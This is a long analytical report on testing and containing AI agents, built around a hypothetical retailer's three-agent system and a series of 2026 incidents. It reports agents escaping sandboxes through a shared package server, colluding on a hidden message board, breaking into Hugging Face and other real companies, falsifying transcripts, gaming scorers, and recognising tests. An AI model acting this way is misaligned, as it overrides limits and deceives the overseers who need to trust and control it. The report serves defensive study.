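All of this assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in live use, which there is growing reason to doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. It did so most often in scenarios about matters such as resisting shutdown, where evaluators most need reliable results.

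A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, but its suspicion makes good results hard to interpret. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt to sabotage safety research, whereas Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. It advised caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well models can tell test scenarios from deployment.

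The same doubt applies to the follow-up to the July incident. Anthropic and AISI each found that newer models were much less likely to behave as Mythos 5 had. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. The difference matters to the retailer because only better training would carry over to its live tickets.

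Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. Kumari reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 often reasoned that real targets were simulated, and used this to justify going ahead. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes similar reasoning in one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, where the model noted that its attack would be real and then reasoned itself out of that conclusion. So telling an agent that nothing in a test is real may make the test more dangerous if that is false.

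Using real conversations seems to make tests harder for models to recognize, at least in chat. In the replays by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Agents have more clues, since an empty inbox or overly tidy replies from a bank could also reveal the test.

### Starting with a few real tickets

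If no test resembles live use closely enough, the retailer could treat early live use as the test. It might give the agents 1% of its tickets, have staff read every result, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues for relying less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

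This answers much of the above well. The tickets come from real customers, including those who share an address, and there is no artificial setting for the agents to recognise. The retailer can also compare what it sees with what its tests predicted, as Williams and colleagues do after a release, and learn how far to trust the next forecast.

Testing on a small share of live tickets is slow, though. If the agents handle 1% of 1,000 tickets a day, they will take 100 days to complete 1,000 runs, and even if all of those are clean, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. The retailer can learn faster by giving the agents more tickets, but any fault would then affect more customers.

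The count also includes only the harm that someone notices, and a customer may never find out that the shop emailed her details to somebody else. If the staff catch only half of the harmful events, 1,000 tickets with no reported harm are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%, instead of 0.3%.

Even good monitoring usually catches a problem only after the agent has acted. Anthropic lists this as a drawback of monitoring live systems, because problems reach users before the developer knows about them. In the British test, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but by then an agent had already been writing to real people. Staged release limits how many customers a fault can reach before somebody notices, which is often enough protection when the fault is an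 $80 refund, but not when it discloses a customer's address in the first batch of ten.

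## What do several agents add that a test of one cannot show?

The retailer's three agents could each pass a separate test and still delete the daughter's account when they work together. To save money, the retailer could test them one at a time. Staff would give the ticket agent 200 tickets and grade its summaries, give the records agent 200 summaries and grade its refunds, and test the email agent in the same way. Because staff would write the summaries for the records agent's test, that agent would never have to work from a misleading one.

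Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together. They work at the Gradient Institute, which also wrote the 2026 report for the Australian government. The 2025 report covers agents run by one organisation and explains six ways they can fail together, mostly through invented examples. The 2026 report adds agents that belong to different organisations or meet on the open internet. This wider case can apply even to the retailer, which owns all three of its agents. Reid and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that if a customer has her own AI agent write the ticket, the system includes a fourth agent that the retailer doesn't control.

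### Guesses that turn into facts

The customer wrote that she *seemed* to have two accounts. The ticket agent might shorten this to "customer has a duplicate account, please remove". The records agent gets only this summary, so it can't tell that the customer was unsure.

In an example from the 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks, each doing its job correctly but with the wrong number.

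Something similar, with less at stake, happened in the AI Village, a public experiment described in the 2026 report in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

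Later agents don't seem to correct many earlier errors. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents working in sequence produced a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

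The 2026 report's main remedy is to replace free text with a form. The retailer's form could include a field for whether anyone has confirmed that both accounts belong to one person, and the records agent would stop if that field was empty. This should work well for missing information, but it won't help if the ticket agent enters "yes" when nobody has confirmed it.

### Requests that turn into orders

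The ticket agent can't issue refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has already approved one, and the ticket agent passes this to the records agent as "manager-approved refund, $80". The records agent has permission to issue refunds, so it issues this one. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but the company has paid a refund based on a customer's unverified claim.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The problem is much older than language models, but according to the 2026 report, agents built on them are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to check whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. The report recommends checking authority again at each privileged action and giving each agent in a chain narrower permissions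 than the one before. Here, the refund tool would look up the manager's approval in the company's own system and ignore any mention of it in the summary.

### Two correct writes and one wrong record

Retailers would normally run several copies of the records agent at once. If the customer emails twice about the same charge, a different copy may pick up each ticket. Each copy checks the payment history, sees a charge with no refund, and refunds $80. Both acted correctly on what they read, but the second copy's information was out of date by the time it acted.

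Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades, for example by having a database reject a write if the record has changed since the program read it. Agents make it harder because they may spend minutes reading policies and writing messages between the read and the write, and because the money and the customer record often sit in different systems. A test that runs one ticket at a time will never reveal the fault, however many tickets it includes.

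### Whose goal is it?

Suppose the email agent has instructions to close every ticket the same day. It can't write to the customer until the records agent has finished, so it keeps asking that agent to resolve the account problem today. Those messages stay in the records agent's prompt. After a few of them, the records agent may in effect adopt the email agent's goal and delete a record it would otherwise have left alone, although its own instructions don't mention speed.

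The 2026 report uses the term "shared-understanding drift" for the broader pattern in which agents adapt to one another until their understanding of the task no longer matches what their principal (the person or company they act for) intended. There is less evidence for this than for errors passed along a chain. According to the report, existing benchmarks measure how readily an agent abandons a correct answer under pressure from others, but not how firmly it then holds to the wrong one.

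Agents can also do damage when each sticks to its own goal. In another example from the 2025 report, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to reduce the money tied up in stock. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first starts splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts because the orders are smaller.

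### Who made the mistake?

When the daughter complains, the retailer has to decide what to fix. The log shows that the records agent deleted her account, but the agent was following an instruction in the summary, which was a fair guess at what her mother meant.

For automated auditing, *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Under that definition, the decisive error here is the ticket agent's summary. This is a reasonable way to label a transcript, but it doesn't settle which agent should have checked the first names. The records agent could also have prevented the deletion by comparing them.

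Reid and colleagues point out that sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. More often, the problem is poor record-keeping. If all three agents use one service account, the log may not show which of them acted. An agent may also have started helpers, so the retailer could shut down the records agent after the complaint while a helper kept merging old accounts. The report therefore recommends giving every running copy its own identity, linking it to a named owner, and ensuring that shutting down an agent also shuts down everything it has started.

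### The arithmetic, and where it goes wrong

The retailer might try to estimate the risk of the whole system from its separate tests. If *n* agents each fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for at least one harmful event over many tickets.

The number of pairs of agents that could affect each other grows faster than the number of agents. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* agents, because each agent can pair with *n* − 1 others and *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice.

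| Agents | Possible pairs | Chance that at least one fails, if *p* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 45 | 18.3% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 63.6% |

Each pair of agents is a place to look for trouble, but the number of pairs does not predict how much trouble there will be. For example, only two of the retailer's three pairs of agents exchange messages. The third pair, the ticket and email agents, could still affect each other through the customer record.

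A bigger problem with the failure formula is that the agents' failures aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same tickets. In the extreme case where three agents always fail together, the chance that at least one fails drops from 5.9% to 2%, which helps if any single failure would spoil the ticket. But the chance that all three fail rises from 0.0008% to 2%, so the retailer would gain nothing if it had added the second and third agents to check the first.

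Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time, so some of this agreement is chance, but 60% is still a lot for anyone relying on a second opinion. Using models from different companies should help, but not much if they all read the same misleading summary. The imaginary list spread among the AI Village agents even though they came from different companies.

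Agents also influence one another once they start talking. The 2025 report distinguishes this conformity from the similarity that copies have from the start. Models tend to be agreeable, so an agent that sees three others give the same answer may switch to it, which increases the pressure on the next agent. Hiding the others' answers until each agent has given its own reduces conformity but not the initial similarity.

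Another problem with the formula is that *p* comes from tests with correct inputs. Suppose the records agent goes wrong on 2% of tickets when the summary is right and on 50% when it is wrong, and 2% of summaries are wrong. Its overall error rate is then 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 3%, rather than the 2% measured in its separate test. The formula also leaves out cases like the double refund, in which every agent passes its own test.

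### What happens when researchers run the whole system

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. They closely analyzed 150 transcripts with expert annotators and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. The annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

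The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. About 32% of the recorded failures involved misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, failing to ask for clarification or wandering off the task. The rest fell into two other groups, and tests of single agents might have revealed some of those. The models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the failure rates are probably out of date, though the list of ways to fail is likely less so.

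Two later papers extend this work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. It adds failures that have no counterpart in the earlier list, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies miscommunication only in discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the same miscommunication does no harm.

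Neither classification specifies how the retailer should arrange its agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing a single agent with four arrangements of several agents, using up to nine models and six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. The tools, prompts and total computing budget stayed the same. In the independent arrangement, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debate among themselves. The hybrid arrangement combines a coordinator with some direct messages between agents.

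| Arrangement | Average success | Average turns | Trace-level error factor | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the transcripts. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails more than half the time. They put the corresponding factor for failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent agents and roughly 1 for the other arrangements.

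A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason for caution. If agents work on separate subtasks and their errors are independent, *n* agents can raise the probability of failure at most *n*-fold. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure probabilities under those assumptions. In their own statistical model, the trace-level factor also didn't significantly predict performance after controlling for the other measures (*p* = 0.658).

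The effect of adding agents depended far more on the task than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, and success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 17.0% with independent agents. On common office tasks, perhaps the closest to the retailer's work, debating agents gained a few points and coordinated ones lost about one. The most robust finding was that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on around 45% of tasks. The study measured only task success and factual errors, so it doesn't show which arrangement would mistakenly delete the fewest accounts.

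### A coordinator can stop an error or spread it

The 4.4 for centralised systems suggests that a coordinator contains errors, but *From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It tracks the share of agents that have adopted an error, and reports that errors quickly reach every agent in systems that are densely connected or run through a hub, but build up more slowly in decentralised ones.

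Its model resembles those that epidemiologists use for infections. Let β be the rate at which an error passes along a link, δ the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(*A*) a number that measures how connected the network is (the largest eigenvalue of the table of links). In the early stage, the error grows if

βρ(*A*) > δ.

If all *n* agents can message each other and all links count equally, ρ(*A*) is *n* − 1. The error then grows if β is more than half of δ with three agents, or more than a ninth of δ with ten.

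The two results are compatible because they measure different things and coordinators do different jobs. A coordinator that checks the summary against the original ticket can stop a mistake before any agent acts on it. If it only forwards the summary, it sends any mistake in it to every agent at once.

### When does a second agent help?

A second agent can catch errors the first one missed, and some evidence supports adding one, although most of the evidence discussed so far counts against it. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, arrangements that included checking cut factual errors by 22.7% on average. The largest reduction was 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers that another agent could verify. Independent agents, whose work was not checked, made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Cemri and colleagues raised success by 15.6% by adding a verification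 step, though they found that many existing verifiers checked only superficially.

Despite fewer factual errors, average task success with a coordinator was about the same as with a single agent, possibly because the checking used up computing budget that the agents needed for the work itself. The retailer might pay for more computing to prevent wrong deletions, but the expense wouldn't be worthwhile to prevent a typing error in a ticket summary.

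The benefit depends on how often the checker catches *the first agent's* mistakes. If the first agent errs on a ticket with probability *p* and the checker catches a share *d* of those errors, a share *p*(1 − *d*) of tickets go wrong. Suppose the retailer plants wrong refund amounts in a test and the checker catches 90% of them. With *p* at 2%, the retailer would expect 0.2% of tickets to go wrong. But if half of the real errors involve shared email addresses, and the checker catches none of those and 90% of the rest, 1.1% of tickets go wrong, more than five times as many.

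A second model may help, but what the checker can see probably matters more. If it receives only the ticket agent's summary, it will find that the records agent followed the summary exactly, and approve. If it opens the original ticket and both customer records, it can notice the two first names. It must do this before the refund and the deletion go through, and it must be instructed to check whether the two records belong to the same person, not whether the form is complete.

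Adding reviewers who discuss the case could make matters worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes another case, in which agents criticised one another's views until the group had talked a correct minority out of its answer. The retailer would do better to have each reviewer examine the records alone, and to hold the deletion if any of them thinks there are two customers.

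## Why do agents' effects get past the boundaries set for them?

A second agent that checks the first will still miss some mistakes, so the retailer also needs to limit how far mistakes can spread. The agents need connections to do their work, so the retailer can't cut them off completely. In the containment failures of 2026, agents mostly got out through connections that people had provided on purpose or left open by accident.

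### What an agent needs from outside

Coding agents need many packages, ready-made code that other people publish in public registries, because programmers build most software from them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes how the company supplied packages to agents under test without connecting the agents directly to the internet. Each agent ran in a container, an isolated environment with a command line and other tools. When an agent needed a package, it asked a server inside OpenAI, which fetched the package and passed it on.

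This arrangement is common and safer than giving every agent its own connection. But the server has internet access, so an agent that can make it fetch something other than a package effectively has internet access too. In that case the server is a confused deputy, like the records agent that paid a refund based on a summary. Other things agents need have similar drawbacks.

| Opening | Why an agent needs it | What else can pass through it |
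|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | To build and run software | Requests to outside systems, by way of the server that fetches packages |
| Credentials | To use a service at all | Anything the credential permits, by any agent that holds it |
| Shared storage | To keep results and hand over files | Messages between agents that should be separate |
| Web access | To look things up | Forms, posts, uploads and edits |

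An agent that can look up a visa rule in a browser can also submit a visa application. This is easy to overlook because people think of browsing as reading. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes an October New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and nobody processed them. Willison also quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, on its finding that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts.

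The retailer may have overlooked some of the ways an agent's effects can get past the boundaries it set. For example, if the ticket agent writes "very upset, promise her anything" in a notes field on the customer record, the email agent may act on it a month later.

### Systems that act on what an agent produces

A full list of the openings in an agent's boundary covers only what the agent can reach directly. Its output can also affect things beyond that reach if other systems act on it without checking it.

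Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, as part of a hacking exercise whose target company was fictional. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, previously unknown to the agent, that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

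For that hour, the test could affect any computer that installed the package. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the exercise could have listed those computers beforehand.

Other agents may also act on an agent's output. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI left instructions for one another in a shared package store, which changed what the recipients did. He argues that if personal assistants did the same through email and shared documents, they would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines.

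The retailer's warehouse program probably ships whatever appears in the orders table, so an agent that can edit the table can send a kettle to a stranger without having access to the warehouse. To find out what the agent can affect, the retailer has to trace which programs and people rely, directly or indirectly, on what it writes.

### From a missing file to a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters it uses in its products to find out the most the models could do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took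 part.

The events leading up to the break-in began two months earlier, during more routine tasks. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it had no way to get. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy, and left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the server, so they could do this without breaking in.

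| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet by way of the package server | An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | – |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Staff answered an alert and traced it to the test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
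| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Staff found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline on 5 July |
| 6–7 July | – | Staff brought a rebuilt server online, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them | – |
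| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and began stopping the runs |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. It did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

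The decision on 27 June looks bad in hindsight. The responders had already worked out that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. But when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or didn't see why it mattered. Staff treated the incident as a compromised server. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaws they had found and reported the vulnerability to the software's maker. These steps were sensible, but they left in place agents that had trained while the message board and internet access were working. The agents were online again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came up. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

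This matters for the argument that people should approve risk-bearing transitions. The agents gained new access several times before they did any damage at Hugging Face, so a person could usefully have stepped in at several points. On 27 June staff considered stepping in but let the run continue. This wasn't strictly a human checkpoint, because the agents kept working while staff investigated. But at a checkpoint, staff would have faced much the same question and might have made the same decision.

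Even after OpenAI detected a problem, it didn't stop the agents quickly enough. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### Twelve hundred agents that should have been alone

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.)

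Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never found the board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as outside their task but took part because it might help the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little of their computing budget left volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own scores, so that the rest could learn from the results. METR thinks that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did.

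METR's team had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it relied heavily on AI models to read them. METR says the models were often unreliable, so its counts of what agents were trying to do are rougher than its count of messages.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs are different from the records METR received.

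### Tasks that nobody could finish

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%) in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

METR says that some of the unsolved tasks were impossible, because the vulnerability couldn't be turned into an attack. The benchmark's developers hadn't intended this. An agent given such a task could give up or look for another way to score, and OpenAI had trained its research model not to give up. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

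OpenAI and METR differ slightly on why the agents broke into another company. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

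Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. A customer might want a refund for a purchase she made with a card that has since expired, when the records agent can only refund the original card. If the agent's instructions treat an open ticket as a failure, it has a reason to look for access it wasn't given. The retailer could remove much of that reason by letting the agent finish its part of the job by reporting that it can't issue the refund and handing the ticket to a person.

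### Open doors at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, whether or not it did, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them.

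In these cases, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because the contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the test machines connected. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four separate runs. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but this never made it stop. An internal research model did stop when it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

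Irregular's environments were involved in the other companies' incidents too. According to a Meta statement reported by Reuters in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. One unnamed source told Mann that the model also changed that company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta didn't mention any changes in its statement.

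Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, again in a test by Irregular. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison's log, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model ended each intrusion when it determined that the company was real, and that it did no harm. Google had known about the intrusions since July but thought they didn't warrant disclosure, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI has also reported that one of its models attacked a real website in an Irregular test because the fictional target had the same name.

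Agents at the UK AI Security Institute needed no opening that anyone had overlooked, because the institute had given them internet access deliberately.

### Bad sandboxes or capable agents?

There is good evidence for attributing these failures to badly configured sandboxes, which competent engineers can fix. One contractor's mistakes led to incidents at four companies, and the models often got in using weak passwords or exposed credentials. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports a check of recent evaluations that ran inside the company's own sandbox tooling. Anthropic found configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach outside systems.

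OpenAI's environment was harder to escape, but it too had familiar security faults. Many agents shared one credential, agents meant to be separate used one server, and staff let a suspicious run continue. A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that instructions and policies can't make up for weak infrastructure. In a letter to Meta (2026), Senator Blunt Rochester's office does not accept misconfiguration as an excuse and calls for federal containment requirements.

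This reading is incomplete, because OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI hadn't written. Checking a sandbox against a list of known mistakes can't catch such flaws. After OpenAI closed the flaws it had found in early July, the agents found another within days.

The number of agents makes this worse. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a boundary, and a company runs 20,000 of them. The chance that at least one gets through is

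1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86.5%.

If the company adds a second boundary that is just as strong and has unrelated flaws, an agent working alone has a one in 100 million chance of getting past both. The chance that any of the 20,000 agents succeeds is then about 0.02%.

Most of that protection disappears if the agents can share what they find. If one agent gets through the outer boundary and tells the others how, they can all try the inner one. Each boundary then has to fail against only one agent, and the chance that both fail is about 0.865 × 0.865, or 75%. The inputs are invented, and real agents wouldn't all try equally hard, but the message board did let agents build on one another's discoveries in this way. Keeping agents from communicating therefore protects nearly as well as adding another boundary, and it should be checked just as carefully. OpenAI's package server weakened both protections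 because it gave agents a route to the internet and a place to leave messages.

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, to have the model try to escape it under close supervision, and to confirm that every task has a solution. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as facts, which may be false.

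Anthropic now blames its incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as on the open internet connection. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. After more analysis, it decided that it had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the PyPI transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

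In August OpenAI said that many of its workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September an agent still reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. The incident is a partial test of whether better engineering is enough. It is strong evidence against relying on the new protections if the sandbox already had all of them, but much weaker evidence if some had yet to be added.

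The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has a similar entry from October. In a test by Trajectory Labs, agents given an impossible benchmark task probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI and posed as employees to ask for information. They reached the site again in a later, unapproved test, although a redirect should have kept them away. Epoch reported that the agents had obtained nothing confidential.

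AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*, a Russian-language article, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 episodes in which the company lost control of agents during testing. That figure may include many minor cases. Two days later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

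Besides the strength of the sandbox and the capability of the agent, the agent's instructions also seem to affect whether it gets past its boundaries. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from OpenAI's products. This drop did not come from a stronger sandbox or a weaker model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments are preliminary and OpenAI's report attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex in another. It still seems large enough to count the agent's instructions as a layer of protection.

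They are not enough on their own, though. If a 100-fold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have remained, and any of them could have posted what it found for others to use. Newer models don't remove the problem either. In one exercise from Anthropic's simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

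Laboratories that run thousands of highly capable agents on hacking tasks should therefore expect any single boundary to fail eventually, even if competent people built it. The retailer, by contrast, runs a few agents on routine work with the product safeguards on, so an overlooked permission is much more likely to cause trouble than a newly discovered flaw. Good engineering would prevent most of that trouble, but it would not prevent a wrong refund that stays within the agent's limits.

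## Which actions can be undone, and can a system tell beforehand?

Some wrong refunds will stay within the agent's limits and get through, and how much they matter depends partly on whether the retailer can undo them. If a program could work that out before the agent acts, the retailer would know which steps to hold for a person. Waghmare and Sufi attempt this for several hundred real tools. They start from three conditions for exact restoration:

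- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy that someone saved before the action.
- The operator can write that state back with the authority it already has, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain the information needed to undo an action even when the organization that keeps the log lacks the access to undo it. If a retailer's log holds every field of a deleted customer record but only the software vendor can write to that table, the retailer has to ask the vendor to restore the record.

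### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no external state that the operator has said it cares about | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
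| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to a state the operator accepts as equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access, credentials or availability belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible. Disclosures and unrecoverable destruction belong here | Never act without authorisation |

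A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The steps of the refund ticket might be classified as follows.

| Steps | Action | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4–8 | Reading tickets, records and policies | R0 |
| 3, 11 | Messages between the retailer's own agents | R1, until the other agent acts on them |
| 9 | Refunding $80 | R3, or R2 if the payment provider lets the retailer cancel a refund for a fixed fee |
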